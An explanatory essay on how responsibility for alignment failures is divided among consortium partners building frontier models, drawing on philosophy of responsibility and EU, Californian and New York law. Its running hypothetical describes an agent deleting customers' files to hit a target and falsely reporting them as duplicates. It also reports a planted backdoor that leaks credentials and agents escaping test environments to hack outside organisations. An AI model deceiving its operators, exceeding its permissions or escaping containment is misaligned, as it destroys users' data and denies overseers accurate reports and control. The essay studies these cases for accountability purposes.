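# Who answers for alignment failures when a frontier model is built by a consortium

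## How a consortium builds a model and what answering for it means

In AI development, a consortium is a group of independent organisations that build one model together, whatever the legal form of their agreement. Organisations usually form one because of the cost. At the launch of one such group, Kari Briski of the chipmaker NVIDIA called building frontier models, the most capable of their time, "a major investment most organizations can't make alone" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

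Consortia have been building AI models for a few years. The BigScience Workshop built BLOOM, a language model (a program that learns statistical patterns from text and uses them to write). *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) puts the project's size at more than 1,000 contributors from 66 nations and 250 organisations. The company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government subsidised time on a supercomputer.

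If one company builds and runs a model that causes harm, that company is the obvious one to question first. A consortium's model is the work of several organisations, so it may be unclear which of them must explain the harm, put it right, pay for it or take the blame.

### From data to a running system

Linåker and colleagues divide the life of an open model into pretraining, post-training and reuse after release. Assigning responsibility requires a finer division, into data, pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation, deployment and monitoring, because a different organisation can do each job.

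The data partner gathers text, images or records, cleans them and decides what to keep. It hands over a dataset, ideally with notes on where the material came from. Pretraining, the largest and most expensive stage, comes next. The model starts with random weights, the numbers that determine its output, and software repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's predictions of the data. This stage produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights, and some early test scores. The result, called a base model, has broad knowledge of language and facts but no consistent way of responding to users.

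During fine-tuning, developers show the model examples of good answers, or ask people to compare answers and then reward the model for the kind people preferred. They may also add filters against harmful output. Most deliberate work on a model's values happens at this stage, although the fine-tuner has to start from the model the pretraining partner delivered. The fine-tuner then passes on a new set of weights, along with safety tests and benchmark scores.

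Evaluation happens at several stages. The pretrainer tests the base model, the fine-tuner tests the refined one, and the deployer should test it again. Microsoft's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super NIM microservice*, a catalogue page for one of NVIDIA's models, warns that integrators need to do further testing on data from the specific use. Deployment then connects the model to users, instructions and software tools, and the deployer decides what the model may access. Monitoring means watching what the model does from then on, keeping logs, and reporting faults to people who can fix them.

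Who monitors the model depends a good deal on whether its weights are open, meaning that anyone may download them. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet usually runs the safeguards itself. With open weights, the operator does that work. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) lists the operator's responsibilities, which include access controls, usage monitoring, safeguards against inappropriate content, vulnerability management and legal compliance. News of a fault may still reach the original developers, but Linåker and colleagues describe the channels as mostly informal, such as discussion boards, chat servers and mailing lists.

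A partner that receives a file of weights can't inspect it by reading samples, as it could with a dataset. Markovic (2026), in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, summarises a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise recipients to check a cryptographic signature before they test anything, because tests show only how a file behaves, not where it came from. The two companies also warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on tasks. A partner that measures only task performance would therefore miss the damage.

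Some developers pass on much more than weights. NVIDIA also publishes the datasets, training recipes and evaluation recipes for its Nemotron models, which a later partner can use in an investigation. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit organisation, mapped the chain of companies from data providers to application developers and concluded that many of them should have duties to reduce risk.

### An agent with four makers

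In a hypothetical consortium, a university supplies the data, a cloud company pretrains the base model, and a start-up fine-tunes it into an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself using software tools. A telephone company deploys the agent to manage the online storage it offers customers, and sets a target for how much space the agent should free.

The agent meets the target by deleting customers' stored files. It hides this from the telephone company by reporting the deletions as the removal of duplicate copies. Nobody at the four organisations asked for the deletions or the false reports, and no outsider tampered with the system. The telephone company learns what happened only when customers look for their files.

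This is an alignment failure, meaning harmful behaviour that comes from a model pursuing aims or habits its makers did not intend. In misuse, a person supplies the harmful aim and the model does harm by obeying, as the agent would have if an employee with a grudge had ordered it to wipe an account. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) make the same distinction in passing in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, where they list misalignment and misuse as separate reasons someone might need to shut a model down. An ordinary defect is different again. A storage server may crash, a faulty script may delete more than the agent told it to, or the model may misread a date and clear the wrong folder. A mistake like that misreading would not normally come with a false report to cover it up.

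Cases are not always this easy to classify. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a small open model. When the model met a certain trigger while running inside a coding tool, it handed over a project's credentials. This is misuse because somebody planted the behavior, but to the victim it looks as if the model has an aim of its own, and in a consortium it could take a long investigation to establish the cause. Other cases are mixed. If the start-up's fine-tuning accidentally weakens the model's refusals and a criminal takes advantage, the harm involves both the criminal's purpose and a change that no maker intended.

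Unlike a single maker, a consortium may also have partners who want different things from the model. The telephone company may have wanted the agent to clear out old files aggressively, while the university assumed it would never delete anything without asking. If the partners never wrote down what the model should do, they can argue afterwards about whether it failed at all.

### Real consortia and near-consortia

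The largest current example is the Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA (2026) announced in March with eight other companies: Mistral AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI, Black Forest Labs, Perplexity, Sarvam, LangChain and Cursor. NVIDIA and the French developer Mistral build the base model together on NVIDIA's cloud service. The other members contribute data, evaluations and expertise, mainly for post-training. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, provides test datasets and performance requirements from real use, LangChain contributes experience with agents, and Sarvam works on languages and local culture. The plan is to publish the model openly and to base NVIDIA's Nemotron 4 family on it. Channel Post MEA's *NVIDIA Unveils Nemotron 3 Ultra for AI Agents* lists H Company, NAVER Cloud, Nous Research and Prime Intellect as additional members.

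As of early December 2026, the coalition has not released its model. In October Mistral described the base model as work in progress, and on 1 December NVIDIA said it would release Nemotron 4 Super, the first of the new family, which will carry NVIDIA's name, in early 2027. Two models released in 2026 are easily mistaken for the coalition's. One is Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B A55B* (2026), lists NVIDIA Corporation as the developer. The other is Mistral Large 4, which Mistral trained in data centres it operates.

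In its March announcement, NVIDIA described in some detail who contributes what, but did not assign responsibility for safety to anyone. The closest it came was in the small print, which leaves the development, release and timing of product features to NVIDIA's "sole discretion". This is standard wording for investors, and the disclaimer of liability beside it covers late or missing products, not harm from a finished one. Still, the "sole discretion" wording is consistent with NVIDIA holding the release decision, meaning the power to release a model, refuse to release it or withdraw it.

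NVIDIA's risk framework supports the same conclusion. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sorts models into five classes by use, capability and autonomy. For a model in the top class, which covers those with a "wide-variety of undefined capabilities", an independent committee, for instance NVIDIA's own ethics committee, should approve a detailed assessment. One class lower, the head of a business unit approves. Customers then receive information about risks on the model card. NVIDIA had no frontier model under development when the framework took effect in August 2025, so its staff did not write it with a coalition in mind. If the company applies it unchanged to Nemotron 4, Mistral could build half of the base model and have no vote on whether it is safe to release.

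Some of the safety work on Nemotron has moved to other firms. After NVIDIA and partners published a set of tests called Model Risk Bench in October, some of the listed risks still had no public test. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) describes how Scale, a company that sells data and fine-tuning, wrote the missing tests and then trained Nemotron to do better on them. Each test pairs a request the model should refuse with a similar, legitimate one it should complete, so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything. This work is useful, but it does not settle who would have answered for the gaps if Scale had not done it.

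Britain has a looser arrangement. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that eleven institutions, including BT, HSBC, Lloyds and BAE Systems, had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the young British lab Cosine. They are to help shape Lumen Sovereign, a model that Cosine plans to train on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The signatories look at least as much like future customers as builders. A memorandum of understanding usually records intentions and creates few legally enforceable duties, so it is a poor guide to who would answer for the finished model.

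In the most extreme case, training has no lead partner. Kryś and colleagues distinguish decentralised training from distributed training, which people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates work across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, volunteers or small firms lend processors over the internet without central coordination. In both, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites merge their copies from time to time. Newer methods cut the traffic between sites by a factor of up to 500. During the training of Prime Intellect's model INTELLECT-1, the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

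In a fully decentralised network, newcomers could join without anyone's permission, cryptographic proofs would verify their work, and training would continue if any one machine dropped out. Kryś and colleagues describe this as a system with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". In July 2025, they noted that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised. Existing projects still relied on a central server to merge the copies of the model, or on an organisation to direct the machines. Prime Intellect and Nous Research, the two firms best known for these experiments, later joined NVIDIA's coalition, which trains on NVIDIA's cloud.

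None of these efforts has yet produced a frontier model. The Nemotron Coalition comes closest because of its two main builders. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 54 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a programming test for AI agents, while the Chinese open models Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 scored 67 and 64 percent. Mistral rates its Large 4 as competitive with the world's strongest open models, but this is its own assessment and does not cover closed models. Lumen Sovereign was a plan when Cosine announced it. The decentralised training runs that Kryś and colleagues examined had produced models of up to about 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), a hundredth of the size of Mistral Large 4. These models performed worse than others of the same size.

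### What it means to answer, and to whom

Answering for a failure can mean explaining what happened, correcting or withdrawing the model, paying for the harm, or deserving blame or punishment. People often conflate these, and a single company usually does bear them all, but in a consortium of four they may fall to different partners.

Explaining a failure requires records and access. The telephone company has the agent's logs and can show which files went and when, but it did not train the model and may not know why the agent learned to conceal things. Correcting a failure requires control over the weights or the running system. The telephone company can switch the agent off in minutes, but only someone able to retrain it can remove its habit of concealing things. If the partners have published the weights, withdrawing them stops new downloads but does not affect existing copies.

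Paying for harm does not always require fault. An insurer can compensate every customer without having done anything wrong, and some laws make a business pay for certain harms however careful it was. Blame and punishment normally do require fault, meaning that somebody knew of the danger, or should have known, and went ahead. The start-up might deserve most of the blame but be unable to pay for any of the lost files.

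What the partners owe also depends on whom they owe it to. Duties to regulators mostly apply before anything goes wrong, and consist of testing, keeping documents and reporting incidents. The EU's AI Act, for instance, places many of them on the "provider" that markets a model under its own name. Liability to victims begins when harm occurs. A customer who has lost files wants compensation and has little interest in which training stage was at fault. A partner that has compensated the customers may then bring a contribution claim to recover the other partners' shares, or may rely on an indemnity, a promise in their contract to cover its loss. An indemnity does not bind the customers, who never signed it, so even if the start-up agrees with the telephone company to bear every loss, the customers can still sue the telephone company.

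The legal form of the consortium determines what its members owe each other and sometimes what they owe outsiders. Under a contract, the members stay separate and each owes the others what it promised. In a partnership, they run a business together for profit, and in many legal systems each partner is personally liable for all the partnership's debts. A jointly owned company is a separate legal person, so it owes its own debts and its owners normally lose no more than they put in. States create a treaty organisation by international agreement, and it often has immunity from national courts.

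The members do not have the final say on their consortium's legal form. Under English and American law, a partnership can arise unintentionally if the parties in fact carry on a business together and share its profits. At the launch of the Nemotron Coalition, Robin Rombach, the head of Black Forest Labs, spoke of coalitions "between independent partners". A court deciding what each member owes would look beyond that phrase and consider how the members actually divide the work, the control and the profits.

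## How everyone can do their part and nobody answer

Each of the four makers of the storage agent could do a competent job, and the customers could still lose their files. Political theorists described this problem in government before philosophers applied it to software. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) called it the problem of many hands. In a modern state, so many officials contribute to a decision, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

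People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the group as a whole. Thompson rejected both responses, later explaining in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or equally innocent, whatever each of them did. Blaming individuals who could not have prevented the harm is unfair and gives people little reason to be careful. He would rather ask whether each person's acts or omissions helped cause the harm, and whether that person acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

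The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended discussion of the problem to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer denied that the machine could do this until Fritz Hager, a physicist at one of the hospitals, worked out how to reproduce the fault.

Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) summarise the four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum identified. One is the problem of many hands. Another is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, which lets developers dismiss their errors. A third is using the computer as a scapegoat, as if it were a moral actor that had made the decision. The last is ownership without liability, where a company claims the software as its property but accepts no responsibility for the damage it does.

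Two of these barriers are higher for the storage agent than they were for the software of 1996. An ordinary bug comes from a line that a programmer wrote, but nobody wrote the agent's habit of reporting deletions as the removal of duplicates, so the start-up can fairly convincingly call it a quirk of large models. An alignment failure also makes the computer an easy scapegoat, because by definition the makers did not intend the harmful aim. The telephone company could truthfully say that the agent deceived it, but it would still have to explain why it relied on the agent's own reports.

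### The conditions for blame

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually set two conditions for praising or blaming someone for an action. The person must have had enough control over it, and must have known enough about what they were doing. Writers on engineering ethics often use a longer list of five:

- **Capacity:** the party can reflect on its actions and choose between them. Few people would say this of the storage agent, which is why blaming it leads nowhere.
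- **Causal part:** something the party did or failed to do contributed to the harm.
- **Knowledge:** the party knew of the danger or should have known.
- **Freedom:** nobody forced the party to act as it did.
- **Wrongdoing:** the party broke a rule or fell short of a duty.

*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart, 2015) defines the problem as occurring when it is reasonable to hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome, but not to hold any individual in it responsible (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). The individuals in this definition are people, so applying it to a consortium means treating whole organisations as the members. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can be a moral agent. Thompson doubts that the answer matters much in practice, since a court can fine an organisation either way.

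### Four sets of excuses

Suppose the university's data included thousands of forum posts in which system administrators describe clearing disks and telling their managers that they had deleted only duplicates. The university can admit that the posts played some part, but it gathered them two years before anyone proposed a storage agent, and it can argue that it could not have known what another organisation would build. It can add that almost any large collection of internet text contains similar posts.

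The cloud company used a standard method on the data it received. Its base model had no consistent behaviour, so testing it for honest reporting would have meant little. If the company broke no rule, it can deny wrongdoing. It can also say that another pretrainer would have delivered much the same model.

The start-up has more to explain. It fine-tuned the agent by rewarding it for reporting that tasks were finished, and its graders read the reports without checking the disks. It can say that the telephone company never gave it access to a realistic storage system, so it could not have known how the agent would behave on one. It may also say it lacked freedom, because the consortium's contract fixed both the delivery date and the base model.

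The telephone company set the target and gave the agent permission to delete. It can also plead ignorance, because the start-up's documentation listed no tendency to conceal things and the agent's reports looked normal for weeks.

Some of these excuses are weak, such as the claim that somebody else would have done the same thing, which Thompson calls the excuse from alternative cause. If the cloud company may use it because another pretrainer was available, that pretrainer could have used it too, and so could the next. Thompson doesn't accept the excuse because it would clear every possible culprit and leave nobody responsible.

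The excuse is harder to answer when the outcome had more causes than it needed. Van de Poel and Sand (2023), in *Responsibility beyond control*, discuss a case by the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson in which three people, unaware of one another, each pour a substance into a lake. Two portions are enough to poison it. The lake would still have been poisoned if any one of them had not done so, so under a strict test of control, none of them is responsible, though most people would say that all three are.

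The storage agent's case could have the same structure if any two of the forum posts, the start-up's rewards and the telephone company's target would have been enough to produce the false reports. Because all three were present, the university, the start-up and the telephone company could each truthfully say that its own care would have changed nothing. Van de Poel and Sand suggest a weaker test, which a party passes if its action would have made the difference in at least one possible scenario. If the telephone company had set no target, the outcome would have depended on both the university and the start-up, so both pass. The telephone company passes too, because its target would have made the difference if either of the other two factors had been absent. Van de Poel and Sand concede that their test may be too weak. It would probably also count the firm that supplied the cloud company's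 electricity, and only the conditions of knowledge and wrongdoing would then excuse that firm.

Whether ignorance is an excuse depends on what a competent party should have expected. For Thompson, an executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, if they should have foreseen that mistakes of that kind were likely. This counts against the telephone company and the start-up. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) lists known hazards of AI agents, including that an agent may put its user's aims above customers' interests or break free of constraints that block its goal. A company that gives such an agent a numerical target and permission to delete can hardly claim in late 2026 that nobody could have foreseen the result. The university's ignorance is much easier to excuse.

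Thompson observes that officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they disliked all their options. He compares them to the sea captain in Aristotle who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The start-up could not choose its base model, but it could have told the other partners that it had never tested the agent on real storage.

The start-up and the telephone company therefore each bear some blame, and the cloud company and the university bear little or none. But the faults may look small beside the harm. One company skipped a test and another trusted a report, and thousands of people lost their family photographs. Thompson accepts that the blame often adds up to less than the damage, even when investigators have given every individual a fair share.

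### Responsibility assigned in advance

The excuses above all concern past events. Van de Poel and his co-authors call responsibility for such events backward-looking, and divide it into accountability, blameworthiness and liability, which roughly match explaining, deserving blame and paying. Forward-looking responsibility, in their account, is either an obligation to see to it that something does or does not happen, or the virtue of being a responsible person.

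The backward-looking kinds of responsibility don't all require the same degree of control. Van de Poel and Sand give the example of someone who suddenly slaps another person. The victim may fairly demand an explanation, even if a seizure moved the arm and blame would be wrong. On some accounts, the person should also help the victim, simply for having caused the injury. By the same reasoning, the university may owe the other partners an explanation of its forum posts, although it deserves no blame for them.

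Van de Poel and Sand borrow their description of forward-looking responsibility from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Someone who must see to an outcome has to make sure some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change or replace it if it doesn't. They need not do the work themselves. If the consortium had made one partner responsible for ensuring that the agent reported honestly, that partner might have arranged for a separate program to compare the agent's reports with the disks, and looked at the results every week.

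Assigning such duties beforehand is the usual remedy for the problem of many hands, because it makes later blame much easier to place. Investigators can ask whether the partner in charge of checking the reports checked them, instead of working out how much each of four organisations contributed to a behaviour the model learned. In Thompson's version, which he calls prospective design responsibility, named overseers monitor an organisation's structure and make or recommend changes when they see a weakness. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame, even if many people contributed to the disaster.

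Thompson's case most like a consortium is the 2010 explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers. BP, Halliburton and Transocean shared the work on the well, and a national commission found identifiable mistakes at all three. Halliburton used a cementing procedure with known flaws, and Transocean skipped a certification that might have revealed faults in the equipment. When the rig exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge. Several public agencies oversaw the drilling, but none had overall authority, and the main one had to promote the industry as well as regulate it. Thompson concludes that designers should give conflicting tasks to different bodies and add bodies whose only job is oversight. He notes the irony of adding hands to solve a problem of many hands, but the new ones would have precise duties.

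He also requires overseers to be independent and to know the organisation well. These requirements are hard to satisfy together, because such knowledge usually comes from working inside the organisation. The tension would be strong in a consortium, because the people who understand its model best work for the partners that want to release it.

A partner assigned a duty also needs the power to carry it out. The telephone company could promise to see that the agent reports honestly, but the promise would mean little unless the company could make the start-up retrain the model. Van de Poel and Sand argue that a party may sometimes take on a responsibility that exceeds its present control and then work to gain the control it lacks. Consortium partners would be wiser to do this while they are still negotiating and can demand access to one another's work. Even a partner that carries out its duty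 properly can fail to prevent the harm, and then there may be nobody to blame.

The partners must also agree on who takes which duty. The 2015 book proposes that people help design the procedure for distributing responsibilities, in the hope that they will agree on what is fair. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was sceptical, since people with different moral theories may share no common ground on the question. Commercial partners also have money at stake, which gives each a reason to find it fair that another partner does the monitoring.

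### Whether the gap is real

Some philosophers think that talk of many hands mostly helps people avoid responsibility. Davis (2010), in *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces*, places it in a long tradition of explaining events as the work of the gods, fate or society, to which engineers can add "technology" and "the organization". He examines and rejects seven arguments that certain technologies make it impossible to hold engineers responsible, including those from many hands and from individual ignorance. He thinks they all wrongly assume that the facts alone settle who is responsible. People can take responsibility, and engineers generally do so as part of their profession.

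In the example, an engineer at the start-up knew that the graders read only the agent's reports. On Davis's view, she had a professional responsibility to have someone check the disks, no matter how many other people had worked on the model. This seems right, and it rules out the start-up's vaguest excuses. But she could not have had someone check forum posts that she had never seen, at a university that did not employ her.

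She would also have needed time and backing from her employer. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build AI systems in companies. They found that awareness of ethical and safety problems has grown and work on them has become more routine, but practitioners often still lack the training, expertise and organisational support to do it well. Most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what practitioners experience than of what would help them. They still suggest that Davis expects a good deal of individual engineers, at least under present conditions.

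A different objection concerns how often nobody is responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) call claims that nobody is responsible "too quick" and trace them mainly to faulty method. The later version in *Mind* relies on a condition they call "avoidance potential", which makes precise the idea that we can only hold people responsible if we could reasonably demand that they act otherwise. Roughly, a party meets this condition if it had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the harm.

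The start-up had an alternative, since it could have checked the disks during training. The telephone company could have kept deleted files for 30 days. The university had no obvious alternative short of predicting the whole project. So Braham and van Hees are right about this example, which contains no true void of responsibility. Responsibility is instead fragmented. The telephone company answers for deletions that customers could not reverse, the start-up answers for training that rewarded false reports, and neither answers for the whole event. Fragmentation is probably more common in a consortium than a true void, but it is only slightly better for a customer who wants one organisation to explain everything.

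### Work that nobody can vouch for as a whole

Scientists have had a similar problem with authorship. The author of a scientific paper traditionally vouches for everything in it. The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Rebecca Kukla and Eric Winsberg studied large collaborations in which specialists from many fields and institutions each contribute a part. Each specialist understands their own part and has to trust colleagues for the rest, so none of them can vouch for the whole paper. They also make many small judgements, such as how much evidence is enough or which kind of error would be worse, and colleagues build on the results without knowing that anyone made a choice. The three philosophers think a collaboration needs an explicit model of its own social organisation that includes its members' differing interests and values.

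The documentation for a consortium's model has the same weakness. The university decided which forum posts to filter out, and the start-up decided how many graders to hire. All four partners could sign a joint safety report that none of them could defend in full. Asking each partner to sign only for its own part would be more honest, but no signature would then cover the combination of parts that produced the false reports.

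### Why separate firms make it harder

Nissenbaum wrote mainly about software from a single organisation, which might include components from others. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that most later work on accountability kept this focus on one organisation, while the industry moved to chains of firms that each control their own part and provide it to others as a service. Inside one firm, a chief executive can order the data team to open its files to the safety team. In a supply chain, typically nobody is in overall control, so a partner that wants another partner's records needs a contract, a court order or goodwill.

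Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see. A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with. Members of a consortium have an advantage here because they have met one another. But the horizon also limits what firms know about one another's work. Developers know little about where others will use the model, and deployers know little about how it was trained and tested. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, and in many cases no firm has both. Separate tests don't solve this, since each firm may have tested its part against different dangers.

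Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a user at the end of the chain may never hear of a risk. A supplier may keep the risk confidential for commercial reasons, or may not know it has created one. The risk may also arise only when the parts work together. A consortium agreement can deal with confidentiality by requiring disclosure, but the partners can't disclose a risk that none of them knows about. In the example, the forum posts were harmless until the start-up began to reward reports, and the false reports destroyed nothing until the telephone company gave the agent real files.

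Power is also spread less evenly between firms than the phrase "many hands" implies. A large provider depends little on any one customer, while the customer may depend on it completely. Cobbe and colleagues use this to update Nissenbaum's point about ownership without liability. In the 1990s, software companies sold disks with a licence that disclaimed responsibility. Companies that run AI as a service can also disclaim responsibility for the results, but they can still control how customers use the service and change or withdraw it at will. If the cloud company also hosted the storage agent, such terms might let it shut the agent down overnight and still deny responsibility for everything the agent deleted. Courts do not have to accept this division of roles. In data protection cases, the EU's Court of Justice has consistently given more weight to the facts than to the contract, but it can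 do so only if someone brings a case.

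## The view that one lead organisation should answer

A customer who wants to sue over lost files has to work out which of the storage agent's four makers to sue, and each can blame another. The simplest remedy is to name one of them in advance. On this view, the coordinator, the partner that leads the consortium and deals with outsiders on its behalf, answers for the finished model no matter which partner made the mistake.

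If the four makers had chosen the cloud company as coordinator, customers would send it their claims without having to learn who gathered the forum posts or hired the graders, and regulators would send it their questions. It could not avoid responsibility by proving that the start-up was at fault. The partners would still argue about fault among themselves after the customers had been compensated.

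A company that pays for everyone's mistakes also has a reason to look for them. If the cloud company answered only for pretraining, it would gain little by asking how the start-up's graders worked. As coordinator, it would want to find out before release that the graders never checked the disks. It would also want to test the agent as a whole, including the combination of data, rewards and target that no partner could vouch for alone. It could leave this work to others if it made sure the work was done.

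The coordinator could do all this without taking the blame, but it needs enough money to pay, enough access to its partners' work to find mistakes, and enough power to have them corrected.

### The provider under EU law

The EU has largely adopted this view in regulating AI models. Its AI Act puts the duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to a consortium that has several organisations develop a model for it and then markets it. In that case "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider", though the consortium itself might be, and officials must decide case by case.

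The Commission gives no criteria for this decision. An unofficial summary, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, adds that it depends on "the facts and contractual arrangements". Contracts would be useful evidence of who coordinates, but the official passage does not mention them, so partners cannot assume that a clause in their agreement will determine who the provider is. The name on the model may count for more, since it is part of the Act's definition. Nemotron 4 will carry NVIDIA's name and NVIDIA leads the coalition, so it is the likely provider on both grounds. The answer would be less clear if NVIDIA and Mistral first published the base model under both their names.

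The guidelines bind the Commission in practice, because it has announced that it will base its enforcement on them, but not the EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the Act is final.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some models released under a free and open licence are exempt from the documentation duties. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of computing. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. In its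 published answers to common questions, the European Commission lists the further duties:

- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack.

These duties begin with the main pretraining run and last for the model's whole life. A coordinator could therefore be responsible for security in another partner's data centre, and for a summary of data that a university collected years earlier. Neither the Act's definition of a provider nor the Commission's passage on consortia gives the coordinator a right to its partners' records. It has to obtain that right by contract, along with permission to audit their work, and should do so before the partners start. It has a good argument in those negotiations,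 because without the records nobody could lawfully release the model in the EU.

### When a fine-tuner becomes the provider

Responsibility can also pass to another company that fine-tunes the model. That company becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. It reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the new risks from so large a change.

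If the cloud company used 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model, the threshold is a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁵. An outside start-up that fine-tuned the model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, a twelfth of the original, would fall well below it. But if the cloud company kept its figure secret and the start-up could not estimate it, the Commission would use a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, because the model is one with systemic risk. The same fine-tuning would make the start-up a provider, with all the duties that apply to such models. So a fine-tuner has a strong reason to ask how much computing went into the model it receives.

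However, the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to whether the change will cause an alignment failure. Rewarding the storage agent for reporting finished tasks might take a tiny fraction of the computing used in pretraining and still teach it to lie. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the one-third threshold at present. A firm that made a model's behaviour worse with little computing would therefore usually avoid a provider's duties for the model, though it might have separate duties for the system it built.

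The one-third test may not apply inside a consortium. The Commission reserves it for firms that act independently, and treats any development on the provider's behalf as part of the same model's lifecycle. Who answers for the start-up's fine-tuning therefore depends on whether the start-up counts as a partner or an outsider, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the weights. The cloud company would probably answer for the result if the start-up did its fine-tuning through the cloud company's servers and never held the weights. If the start-up took a copy and worked on it alone, it would look more like an outsider, even if both companies called themselves partners.

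### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions are not enough.

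The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The most serious matter so far concerns two incidents during the summer, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model broke into three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Formal investigations could open in December or January,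 but as of 6 December the Commission had sent the two companies only requests for information (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

In both incidents a single company had built and tested the model, so the Commission knew at once whom to write to. That is some evidence for having one party answer, but neither incident tested the rule on coordinators. Both happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act, which exempts research, covers them. The uncertainty could be greater for a consortium. If its model escaped from a joint test, no partner would yet have placed it on the market under its own name, so the partners could dispute both whether the Act applied and which of them was the provider.

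Having a single provider per model also reduces the regulator's work, which matters if the regulator is short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An office of that size could hardly investigate nine coalition members separately for each model.

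An order to recall the model is useful only if the coordinator can carry it out. A coordinator without authority over the model's release would have to persuade its partners to withdraw the model, and it alone would be fined for any delay. Any organisation that agrees to be the provider should therefore insist on having that authority. Even then, a recall could not retrieve open weights that had already been downloaded.

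EU law gives much less help to the customers who lost their files. Fines do not compensate them, and the Commission notes that its guidelines do not apply to liability law. The provider that must answer to the AI Office is therefore not automatically the party that must pay victims.

### Who counts as the developer in California and New York

In the two American states with laws on frontier models, duties depend on training a model rather than marketing it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. Developers whose annual revenues, including those of affiliates, exceed $500 million have heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows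 these definitions closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It exempts accredited universities to the extent that they are doing academic research.

A coordinator that organised a consortium but left all the training to its partners would usually be the provider in the EU, but it might not be a developer in California or New York unless arranging the training counts as initiating it. The partner that did the pretraining is the most obvious developer in those two states, but in the EU it may have no duties of its own if it works on the coordinator's behalf.

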